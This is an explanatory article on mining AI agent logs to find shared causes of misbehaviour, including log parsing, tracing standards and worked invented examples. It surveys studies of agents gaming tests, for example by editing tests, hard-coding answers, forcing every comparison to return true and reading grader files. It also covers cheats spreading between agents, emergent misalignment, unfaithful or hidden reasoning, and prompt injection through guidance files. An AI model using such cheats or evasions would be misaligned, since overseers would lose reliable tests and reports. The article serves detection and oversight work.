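# Mining AI agent logs for shared causes of misbehavior

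## How one cause produces runs that look different

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. A surrounding program gives the model an instruction, then repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes (read a file, run the tests, search the web) and returns the results until the model stops. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. A trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of a run. It contains the messages, the reasoning that the model wrote down, the tool calls and their results.

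Some runs go wrong in ways that matter beyond the task at hand. For example, a coding agent that cannot make a test pass may delete the test. If a hundred runs out of ten thousand go wrong like this, they may share a cause, meaning one condition without which none of them would have misbehaved. If they do, a single repair prevents all of these failures.

Operators of large computer systems have long faced the same question about crashes and outages. Much of their answer now goes by the name AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations: the use of statistics and machine learning to detect, group and diagnose faults in computer systems from their logs and alerts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models*, credit the term to the consultancy Gartner, in 2016. (In that field a "trace" is the path of one request through a distributed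 system, which is a different thing from an agent's trace.)

### Why faults in ordinary software repeat themselves

AIOps relies on conventional programs logging in a regular way. A programmer writes a log statement once, at one place in the code, and the program prints it whenever execution reaches that place. *LLM4Log* (2026) describes such a statement as a short description of an event combined with a few diagnostic values, such as a user ID. *Detecting Large-Scale System Problems by Mining Console Logs* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2010) gives the example lines "starting: xact 325 is COMMITTING" and "starting: xact 346 is ABORTING", which both come from one statement. Replacing the number and the state with wildcards leaves a template, the fixed part of the message.

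Xu and colleagues studied 29 systems and found that in most of them, 1% to 5% of the lines of code were logging calls. That is too many to track by hand, but the source code contains every one. Working systems also mostly do the same few things in the same order, so a departure stands out in the log even when nothing reports an error. For example, if a write to a file fails silently, the "closing file" line that should follow is missing.

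A bug therefore tends to leave similar evidence each time it causes a crash. Microsoft's crash-reporting service for Windows relied on this. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes how the service collected billions of error reports from a billion machines over ten years and sorted them into "buckets". Ideally, each bucket holds the crashes caused by one bug, and developers start with the fullest bucket.

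### Why agents do not

Only the outline of an agent's trace has this regularity. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that tracing software determines which event sits inside which and attaches labels such as the model's name. But the questions, retrieved documents and model messages are largely free text that arises during the run and does not appear in the source code beforehand.

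Part of the variation is chance. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so the same agent can act differently each time it gets the same input. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that call for several lookups. The models' averages ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs.

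*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured separately how much an agent's tool sequence, tool arguments and final prose answer vary between runs. Its simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The similarity score for two tool sequences was 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The score for arguments was the share of name-and-value pairs that two runs had in common at the same step. Over 1,140 traces from six models, the average scores were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, while final answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Tool calls are therefore a steadier basis for comparing runs than final answers, at least on short tasks. Even the hard tasks in this study took only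 about three tool calls on average, and long runs have far more room to diverge.

Outside the laboratory, tools can also behave differently from run to run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that normally looks up a user's order history but gives generic advice whenever the lookup service limits its requests. Two customers who ask the same question can therefore produce different traces, even though the model is the same.

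The task also shapes the form of misbehavior. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can defeat, and 3,632 runs that defeat them. Its eleven categories of exploit include hollow programs that pass the tests without real logic (2,243 runs), fabricated output (1,071) and replaced or patched system tools (428). One run can fall into several categories. A prompt told the agents to look for exploits, so the counts don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted, but they do give an idea of the range of exploits, most of which are specific to their task.

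An agent can use different strategies to misbehave even when the task and its flaw stay the same. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of coding tasks so that no solution faithful to the specification could pass, which means any pass is a cheat. Agents used four strategies to pass: they edited the tests, redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true, counted calls to a function to return different results for the same input, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. The mix depended on the model. On realistic software tasks with contradictory tests, OpenAI's models such as GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four in more than 14% of their cheating runs, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

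One cause can also produce runs that look alike. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models short programming problems from the same benchmark. The agents were free to edit the tests, but all 55 cheating runs added a special case to the solution instead. An investigator cannot know beforehand whether a cause will produce one form of misbehavior or several.

An agent can also misbehave without triggering an error. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent instructed to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot, but every tool call returns a success code. The fault is that the order of the calls violates the instruction, so a method that looks for abnormal log lines may miss it.

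### Three kinds of shared cause

A shared cause can lie in the environment, in the model, or in what passes between runs.

The environment is everything the agent works in and on, including files, tools, tests, and the grader, which is the program that scores the result. One example of a fault in the environment is a grader that accepts any program that exits with a success code. Researchers call exploiting such a fault reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The scoring rule itself may reward the wrong thing, or a bug may let the agent get around a reasonable rule, though in practice these cases overlap.

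In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models against one leaky grader. A submission could exploit the grader by ending the test program early with a success code, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a configuration file that turns reported failures into passes. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to favor the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B came to favor the configuration file. These two tricks look unrelated in a log, but a stricter grader that called the submitted function directly and compared its output as text blocked all three exploits.

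A disposition is a tendency of the model itself that shows across tasks and environments, so runs that share one may have no file, tool or task in common. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect, called emergent misalignment, under several kinds of training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) defines a persona as a pattern of behavior that fits one personality description across tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives evidence that a persona can act as a cause. It found that four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions in the network's internal activity. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7%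 to zero, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

Information can also travel from run to run, as when one agent leaves a cheating solution in a shared folder and later agents copy it. Hu and colleagues showed submissions from their trained cheaters to models without that training. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions when shown three examples from the Qwen model, and in 84.9% when shown ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The strategy also spread through shared memory and through plans in plain English that other agents then turned into code, so the first run in a chain may contain a sentence describing the cheat and the next may contain a program that carries it out. Such channels can arise without anyone setting them up on purpose, and *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) recommends treating any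 cache, scratch directory or memory service that agents share as a means of communication by default.

This third kind of cause matters statistically because Mehta's calculations assume that runs are independent. If earlier runs have modified a database that later runs use, the runs are not independent, and fifty copies of one trick may be closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

The three kinds combine. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain, in which training and design predispose an agent to fail and immediate conditions trigger the failure. For example, Ghosh reports that on impossible tasks of the same type, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. If the tests had been sound, the tasks would have been possible and the models would not have needed to cheat to pass. If Sonnet had behaved like the other two models,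 most of the cheating would also have disappeared. Either the tests or Sonnet's disposition could be called the cause, and it is more useful to report the one that someone can fix.

### Splitting and merging

Any method that sorts runs into groups can split runs with the same cause across many groups, or merge runs with different causes into one. Both errors also occur in sorting crash reports. A developer blog post from Microsoft (2020) describes buckets that are too coarse and mix unrelated failures, and the opposite problem, "bucket spray". If the sorting rule uses a value that varies between reports of the same problem, like a timestamp or a line number, a problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day fills tens of thousands of buckets with one report each. No bucket reaches the count at which the system files a bug, so the problem goes unnoticed.

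An engineer can group crash reports by ignoring the parts that vary and sorting by the rest. This is harder with agent traces because the wording, arguments and often the sequence of steps vary, and what stays constant ("the agent edited a test file") tends to be too coarse to distinguish one cause from another. For example, one agent edits a test because the user asked for new behavior and the old test no longer applies, while another edits it to hide a bug. A stricter sorting rule separates more of these cases but also splits more groups of runs that share a cause, and a looser rule does the opposite.

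### An invented example

These errors can be counted in the following example, which is invented, as are all its figures. The same example is used for each of the methods discussed below.

An organization runs a coding agent 10,000 times a week. Every run starts from an environment image, a stored copy of the files, tools and grader. In week 1, no image has a flaw. In week 2, 2,000 runs use a new image whose grader an agent can fool, and 120 of them fool it, using four strategies. Each week, 1,550 other runs take the same four kinds of action for legitimate reasons, for example because a test is out of date or the specification lists the answers. These runs occur at the same rate on every image. No run is counted in more than one row of the table.

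| Action | Runs that fool the grader (week 2 only) | Legitimate runs (every week) | All runs with this action, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit tests | 48 | 300 | 348 |
| Hard-code answers | 36 | 200 | 236 |
| Overwrite a results file | 24 | 150 | 174 |
| Use a helper script whose contents are not logged | 12 | 900 | 912 |
| Total | 120 | 1,550 | 1,670 |

The shared cause is the flawed grader in the new image. None of the 120 runs could have exploited a sound grader. However, 1,880 of the 2,000 runs on that image did not exploit the flaw, so it does not force a run to misbehave.

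The base rate is the share of all runs that misbehave, which is 120 out of 10,000, or 1.2%, in week 2 and zero in week 1. Among runs on the new image, it is 6%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that misbehave, and recall is the share of misbehaving runs that the method flags. In week 2, the agent edits tests in 348 runs, 48 of which misbehave. A rule that flags every run with test edits therefore has a precision of 48/348, or 13.8%, and a recall of 48/120, or 40%. A broader rule that flags runs with any of the four actions catches every misbehaving run, so its recall is 100%, but its precision falls to 120/1,670, or 7.2%.

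Precision is informative only when compared with the base rate, which is the precision that random flagging would achieve on average. The test-editing rule's precision of 13.8% is more than eleven times the base rate of 1.2%. A rule that flags helper scripts reaches only 12/912, or 1.3%, so it is practically worthless. In a real measurement, Mehta used disagreement between runs to predict wrong answers, with a precision of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini was wrong on about 28% of questions and Claude on about 18%, so disagreement was a strong signal for Gemini and a weak one for Claude. The base rate can also change while the rule stays the same. In week 1, the test-editing rule flags 300 runs, and all 300 flags are false.

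Sorting the week 2 runs by action makes both grouping errors. It splits the 120 misbehaving runs into four groups, and in each group it mixes them with more than five times as many legitimate runs. Among the helper scripts, legitimate runs outnumber misbehaving ones 75 to one, and the trace lacks the text that would distinguish the two.

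## What agent logs record and what they leave out

If logging software saves only the command that started a helper script, no later analysis of the log can recover what the script did.

### What logging software captures

Wang and colleagues survey 90 studies of agent logs and compare logging methods by ten criteria. Three criteria cover where a method records, five cover what it records, and two cover how it records.

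A logging method can record whole runs, single calls, or communication between agents. Logs of whole runs let an investigator see which events belong to the same run. Logs of calls record each request to the model and each use of a tool. Logs of communication record messages and handoffs, such as when a planning agent passes a subtask to a coding agent.

The five kinds of content are context (which agent acted, and in what state), inputs and results, measurements such as timing and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The survey found that inputs, results and measurements are common in agent logs, while reasoning, permissions and the links between agents are less common. Software can intercept a tool call directly, but a developer has to attach the permission that covered it. Without that, a log may record that an agent deleted a file but not whether the user had allowed it, which can determine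 whether the deletion was misbehavior.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log can be sufficient evidence for one question but not for another. Exact timings for every step can explain why a run was slow, but they don't show whether two runs used the same grader. Some tools reconstruct missing reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild an agent's reasons from its saved state.

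Developers can build logging into the agent's own software or intercept activity from outside, for example at the operating system level. Built-in logging records which agent took which step but misses whatever happens beyond that software. Outside logging captures that activity but is worse at linking it to a particular agent. The survey found few methods that combine the two.

### Spans and the shape of a trace

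Many logging tools organize a trace into spans, following OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for recording what software does. *A²E* (2026) describes a span as one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. All spans in a run share a trace identifier. Each span except the top one also has a parent, the operation it was part of, so the spans form a tree.

In the invented fragment below, a coding agent runs a script and then asks a second agent to review the change. Each span name gives the type of operation and then the agent, model or tool, following a pattern in the documentation of the monitoring company Honeycomb.

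| Span | Parent | Name | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent coder | 0.0 | 20.1 | Task: make the tests pass |
| 2 | 1 | chat model-a | 0.1 | 7.2 | Requests a shell command |
| 3 | 1 | execute_tool shell | 7.4 | 3.0 | "python fix.py", exit code 0 |
| 4 | 1 | invoke_agent reviewer | 10.6 | 9.0 | Request to check the change |
| 5 | 4 | chat model-b | 10.7 | 8.8 | "All tests pass" |

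Real runs are longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans.

The span tree shows which operations ran inside others, but not which information shaped a decision. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. Spans don't record how fresh a memory was, so the failure appears to begin at step 18 instead of step 3.

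Much of the content column is also optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require a trace to record the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, partly because they may contain sensitive information. A trace can therefore follow the standard and omit every word the model read or wrote. By contrast, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records model outputs, tool calls and handoffs by default, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's AI conventions now cover agents and workflows but are still unfinished, with the status "Development".

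When a run involves several agents, its record can be split across separate logs. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. One solution is to send the trace identifier with each message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does this with one span for sending and another for receiving, which the software then links.

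### Programs that the agent starts

Span 3 in the fragment shows that a script ran and exited successfully. The trace would look the same whether the script repaired the code or overwrote the test results. Built-in logging records the command as one action, so it doesn't record the files the script opens or the programs it starts (its child processes).

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by observing the agent from outside its process. The system runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a server. The recording covers the agent and every process that descends from it, and doesn't depend on what the agent reports. In one run, a piece of code that appeared in the agent's trace as a single action had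 connected to a bibliographic service 35 times to look up seven titles.

AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the servers it contacted, each with a count. To compare two runs, it converts the counts for each type to proportions. It then adds up the smaller of the two proportions for every item and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If one run contacts only server A and another splits its connections equally between A and B, the similarity for servers is (0.5 + 0) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. The overall score is the average of the three similarities.

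Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times each on 77 tasks. Sets of runs of the same task scored higher on the measure than sets that included another task in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most. It shows that the measure can distinguish tasks, but not that it can distinguish causes of misbehavior.

In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers inspected the system-level reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of these combinations (18%). In six, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had read the test files used for grading. In two, it had executed the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out the answer. The system-level reports revealed activity that the test results did not, but where an agent's intent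 was unclear, the researchers went back to the ordinary trace, because system calls show what a program did but not why.

The researchers also tested fixed rules that raise an alert on certain system calls, such as reading a private key or contacting an unlisted server. In 25 of 50 runs, they planted a malicious instruction in the agent's guidance files, and the agent carried it out 18 times. The rules caught 14 of the 18 (78%) and raised no false alarms. All four misses were the same attack, which changed a setting in the agent's working folder, where the rules permit changes. These rules would also miss a coding agent that edits tests in its working folder, although the record would still contain the edit.

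Monitoring did not significantly change running time, though with ten runs per condition only a large slowdown would have shown up. All the experiments used one agent program, OpenAI's Codex.

In the invented example, such a record would show which of the 912 helper scripts wrote to the grader's files, but it would not help identify a script that cheated by printing the expected text.

### Written reasoning as evidence

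Many models write out reasoning before they act, but how reliably this text explains their actions varies. In older experiments, researchers planted a hint in a question and checked whether the model mentioned using it. Reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time, according to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found unreliable reasoning without them, including cases where the reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

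A model's logged reasoning can also contain justifications that don't hold up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who took the reasoning at face value would attribute the behavior to an honest mistake about whether the targets were real.

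Similar outputs can follow quite different reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether older models stay faithful to a source text when told to. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's responses, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't have the original instruction, which is a good reason to log instructions along with reasoning.

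There is also evidence that written reasoning can drive actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small agents had to move files, some of which were locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved a locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), however, agents carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning before them, so a stated decision may be a good predictor of the next action but a poor explanation of it.

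Logs from newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning contained. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though not reliably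 over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better base models and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase control over what the model writes. Bühler and colleagues also point out that some providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, so a customer's log contains the agent's actions but no readable reasoning.

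An investigator can still use written reasoning to form hypotheses. A sentence such as "the grader only checks the exit code" is a strong lead, because the investigator can check the grader. The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence that the agent didn't know this.

Agents have also sometimes made records inaccurate. A later section covers one example, a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

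### Metadata that joins runs

Finding what runs have in common requires labels that mean the same thing in every run, however complete each trace is. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's fields for agent spans included the agent's version, the model requested and the model that responded, but not the environment image or the grader's version. Operators can add their own fields, but they must do so before the runs take place.

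In the invented example, an investigator who has identified the 120 misbehaving runs among the 10,000 can see from the image label that all of them used the new image, despite their four different strategies. If the logs omitted that label, the 120 runs would have no recorded attribute in common.

A name alone, such as "latest", is a poor label for an image or grader because a team can replace what it refers to. A hash, a short code computed from the content, changes whenever the content does. Labels also need consistent meanings. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format can mean different things. For example, one toolkit might log every retry of a tool call and another only the final attempt, so their counts would differ even if the agents behaved the same way.

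### The minimum set of fields

Wang and colleagues suggest finding the minimum records an analysis needs by withholding one type at a time and checking whether the analysis still works. The gaps described above suggest that an analysis of shared causes of misbehavior needs at least the following fields.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, passed on to every agent involved | To collect all events of one run, including those in other agents' logs |
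| Time, order and parent of each step | To establish what came first, and to compare runs before and after a change |
| Task identifier | To separate the effect of the task from that of a cause common to many tasks |
| Instructions and full model input | To judge whether an action broke a rule, and what the agent could have known |
| Model output, with reasoning where available | To find hypotheses worth testing |
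| Tool calls with arguments and results | To see what the agent did, without relying on its description |
| Child processes, files and network connections | To see what helper scripts did |
| Permissions in force at each action | To distinguish forbidden actions from allowed ones |
| Exact model version and settings | To find causes in the model, such as a disposition acquired in training |
| Hashes of the environment image, tools and grader | To find causes in the environment |
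| Reads and writes of shared memory and folders, with the run that wrote each item | To find causes that travel between runs, and to avoid counting copies as independent |
| Score and the grader's full output | To find runs that passed without doing the task |

Full traces are expensive to store and may contain private data, so few operators will keep all of this for every run. If the image a run used wasn't logged, an engineer can often work it out from deployment records, as long as the time of the run is known and the old images still exist. There is usually no way to recover what a helper script did inside a virtual machine that no longer exists.

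## Extracting event templates

Ten thousand agent runs can easily produce a million log lines. Most log analysis begins by reducing these lines to a short list of recurring events, a step called template extraction or log parsing. A template is the fixed part of a message. In conventional software, templates come from the source code, but an analyst often has only the log and must infer them from it.

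### The Drain algorithm

He, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Drain*, introduced an algorithm that is still in wide use. Drain reads each line once, as it arrives, and puts it into a group of lines that share a template. It works in five steps:

1. Drain masks values that obviously vary, such as IP addresses, using a few patterns that the user supplies.
2. It counts the tokens in the line (roughly, the words between spaces) and follows the branch of a tree that holds lines of that length. The assumption is that lines from one log statement usually have the same number of tokens.
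3. It follows further branches for the line's first token or first few tokens, because log lines tend to begin with fixed words. A token that contains a digit goes to a catch-all branch. Otherwise "120 bytes received" would create a branch for the number 120.
4. At the end of the branch is a list of groups. Drain compares the line with each group's template, position by position. The similarity score is the number of positions where the tokens are identical, divided by the number of tokens. If the best score reaches a threshold, the line joins that group. If not, it starts a new group and serves as its first template.
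5. When a line joins a group, Drain puts a wildcard in the template at every position where the two differ.

Drain's tree has the same depth everywhere, so Drain compares each line with only a few templates, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of lines. In the 2017 experiments, it parsed 11 million lines from a distributed file system in under six minutes. Pinjia He and colleagues scored it on pairs of lines, checking whether lines with the same true template ended up in the same group. The score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.84 and 0.99 on five sets of logs.

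A threshold that is too high splits lines from the same event into separate groups, and one that is too low merges lines from different events. He and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the system. Wildcards don't count as matches in the score, so a template becomes harder to match as it gains them. A later version of the algorithm, in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (2018), therefore gives each group its own threshold and adjusts it whenever the template gains a wildcard.

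### Five lines parsed by hand

The table below shows Drain applied to five invented lines from a coding agent's log. The first three record tool calls, and the last two are sentences from the agent's reasoning. The only mask replaces numbers with NUM, and the tree uses only the first token. The threshold is 0.4, the default in the current open-source version, logpai's *Drain3*.

| | Line after masking | Best score in its branch | Template after this line |
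|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `edit_file tests/test_login.py replaced NUM lines` | No groups yet | Same as the line |
| 2 | `edit_file src/login.py replaced NUM lines` | 4/5 = 0.8 | `edit_file * replaced NUM lines` |
| 3 | `run_shell python fix.py exit NUM` | No groups yet | Same as the line |
| 4 | `The grader only reads results.json` | No groups yet | Same as the line |
| 5 | `Only results.json matters for grading` | No groups yet | Same as the line |

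All five lines have five tokens, so they start on the same branch and separate at the first token. Lines 1 and 2 both begin with `edit_file` and differ only in the path. Their score of 0.8 is above the threshold, so Drain merges them and replaces the path with a wildcard. The template no longer shows whether the agent edited a test or the program under test. If the next line recorded a run of `report.py`, Drain would merge it with line 3 in the same way, and the script's name would disappear too.

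Lines 4 and 5 mean nearly the same thing, but they begin with different words and end up in separate groups. They would not merge even on the same branch, because no position holds the same token in both.

An engineer can repair the first error with two masks and a deeper tree. One mask replaces the paths of test files with TEST, and the other replaces all other paths with FILE. With the masks alone, the two lines would still agree in four positions out of five and merge, so the tree must also branch on the first two tokens, which separates `edit_file TEST` from `edit_file FILE`. Without the masks, this deeper tree would create a branch for nearly every file name. The repair requires knowing beforehand that test files matter. Masks of this kind cannot repair the second error, because lines 4 and 5 do not consist of fixed text around a changing value.

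### Counts and sequences

A common next step is to count how often each template occurs in each run, or in each file or request in a conventional system. The counts for one run, file or request form a row of numbers called a count vector.

He and colleagues tested this on the file system's log, which covers 575,061 blocks of stored data and has only 29 templates. People had labeled 16,838 of the blocks as anomalous. The detector first gave less weight to common templates. It then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find which template counts usually rise and fall together, and flagged the blocks that did not fit those patterns. With Drain's templates, it found 10,720 of the anomalous blocks and raised 278 false alarms, so 97% of the blocks it flagged were anomalous, compared with 3% of all blocks.

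With perfect templates, however, the detector still missed 34% of the anomalous blocks, compared with 36% when it used Drain's. Nearly all the misses therefore came from the detector rather than the parser. Parsing errors can still cause many false alarms when they affect an important template. One parser with 0.93 accuracy led to 1,907 false alarms, while another with 0.87 accuracy led to 275.

Count vectors ignore the order in which templates appear, but DeepLog (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses it. Its neural network learns from logs of normal operation to predict the next template from the ones before it. If the template that follows is not among the likely candidates, DeepLog reports an anomaly. *LLM-SrcLog* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that models like DeepLog don't adapt to new styles of logging without retraining. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched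 Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) points out that a model that receives only template numbers has no access to the wording of the log line.

The results also depend on the parser. In *DeepParse*, Shetaia and Kauffman (2026) replaced Drain with a more accurate parser to supply templates to LogBERT, a later detector that also learns from template sequences. False alarms fell from 147 to 96 a day on a company's authentication logs and from 211 to 123 a day on its configuration logs.

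Agents pose a further problem for both methods, which detect rare behavior rather than misbehavior. Mehta's repeated runs showed that an agent can approach the same task in several ways, so an unusual next step is weak evidence of misbehavior. Misbehavior can also be common. In the invented example, agents run helper scripts about 900 times a week, and a detector trained on those weeks would treat another run as normal.

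### Parsers that use language models

Language models can identify "admin" in "user admin" as a value, even though it contains no digit. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (Beck, Landauer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 parsers that use language models, nearly all from 2024. Calling a model for every line is slow and expensive, so much of the work since then has aimed to reduce the number of calls.

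DeepParse calls the model only once per system. The model reads 50 varied lines and writes a list of masks, which Drain then applies to the whole log. Shetaia and Kauffman tested DeepParse on logs from 16 systems against Drain3 and LLMParser, which runs a model on every line. They measured grouping accuracy, the share of lines that the parser puts in the right group, and parsing accuracy, the share of lines whose template is exactly right, with every variable part identified.

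| Parser | Grouping accuracy | Parsing accuracy | Time per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain3 | 86.1% | 33.5% | 0.12 s |
| LLMParser (LLaMA-7B) | 88.7% | 95.9% | 28.93 s |
| DeepParse | 94.1% | 97.6% | 0.30 s |

Drain3 usually puts lines in the right group but often misplaces the boundary between their fixed and variable parts. DeepParse corrects most of these errors in about a hundredth of LLMParser's running time. On logs from OpenSSH, a remote-login program, however, its grouping accuracy was 66%, against 79% for Drain3.

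The test conditions were also favorable. Shetaia and Kauffman fine-tuned the model separately for each system on 50 lines they had labeled by hand, which took about half an hour per system. The logs came from LogHub, a standard collection, and Beck and colleagues report that many parsers perform poorly on other data.

Where it can, LLM-SrcLog derives templates from the source code before the software runs. It follows each log statement through the functions that build its message, then asks a language model to write the possible templates. Once the system is running, matching a line to a template is about 1,000 times faster than asking a model to parse it. Source code analysis cannot produce templates for messages with no fixed wording in the code, such as the text of an error object, or for messages from outside libraries whose code is unavailable. LLM-SrcLog passes these messages to Drain3,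 which infers templates from the log.

Most of an agent's trace resembles the log messages that parsers can't reduce to useful templates. The statement that logs an agent's reasoning in effect records whatever the model produced, so its only template is a single wildcard. According to Beck and colleagues, some parsers that use a language model approach Drain's speed because a system has far fewer templates than lines and new templates become rarer as the log grows. These parsers can therefore reuse the model's earlier answers. Almost every sentence in reasoning text is new, so a parser could rarely reuse an answer, and a language model would save little work.

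### Which parts of a trace parse well

Tool calls often need little parsing because the logging software already stores the tool's name and its arguments in separate fields. A template can consist of the tool's name, the names of its arguments and the kind of value each one holds, for example "edit_file, with a path to a test file and a number of lines". Yagubyan found that tool calls also vary less between runs than final answers do.

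The shell is the main exception, because a coding agent can do most of its work through one tool that accepts any command. A template such as "run_shell with a text argument" covers everything from listing a folder to replacing the grader. Engineers can recover some structure by splitting the command into the program it starts, its options and the kinds of files it names. This fails when the agent writes its own program and runs it, because the command then contains only a file name.

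Generated code, like reasoning text, parses badly because the same behavior can be written in different ways. An agent can hard-code an answer with an `if` statement, a lookup table or a constant, and no single template covers all three. A template broad enough to match any `if` statement containing a number would also match a large share of legitimate programs.

### Comparing runs by order and dependency

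Even good templates describe a run only as separate lines. Process mining, a field first developed for business records such as orders and invoices, reconstructs the typical flow of steps from many event logs. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied it to a system of three agents that evaluate a formula together. A manager delegates, a second agent breaks the formula into steps, and a calculator agent does the arithmetic with tools.

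The researchers ran the system 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. They recorded each tool call as an event, identified by the agent and the tool, and built two maps. The first shows how often each step follows another, and the second shows dependencies between calls, inferred from their timing.

The maps showed two unexpected behaviors. The calculator agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to a formula that has none. More seriously, the manager did arithmetic with the tools in most runs, although it was instructed only to delegate. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools reduced this, but it stopped only after the researchers also rewrote the instructions to forbid it more strictly. Templates made of an agent and a tool were enough to identify this violation because the rule was about which agent could use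 the tools.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs an investigator must sample to see a rare branch. If a share *p* of runs takes the branch, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a branch that 1% of runs take, *n* must be at least 299 to bring this chance below 5%. In the invented example, 12 of the 2,000 runs on the new image (0.6%) cheat through a helper script. To meet the same 5% threshold, an investigator would need about 500 runs if sampling only from that image, or about 2,500 if sampling from all 10,000 runs. Even then, the sample would probably contain only a few such runs, and the investigator would still have to recognize them as cheating.

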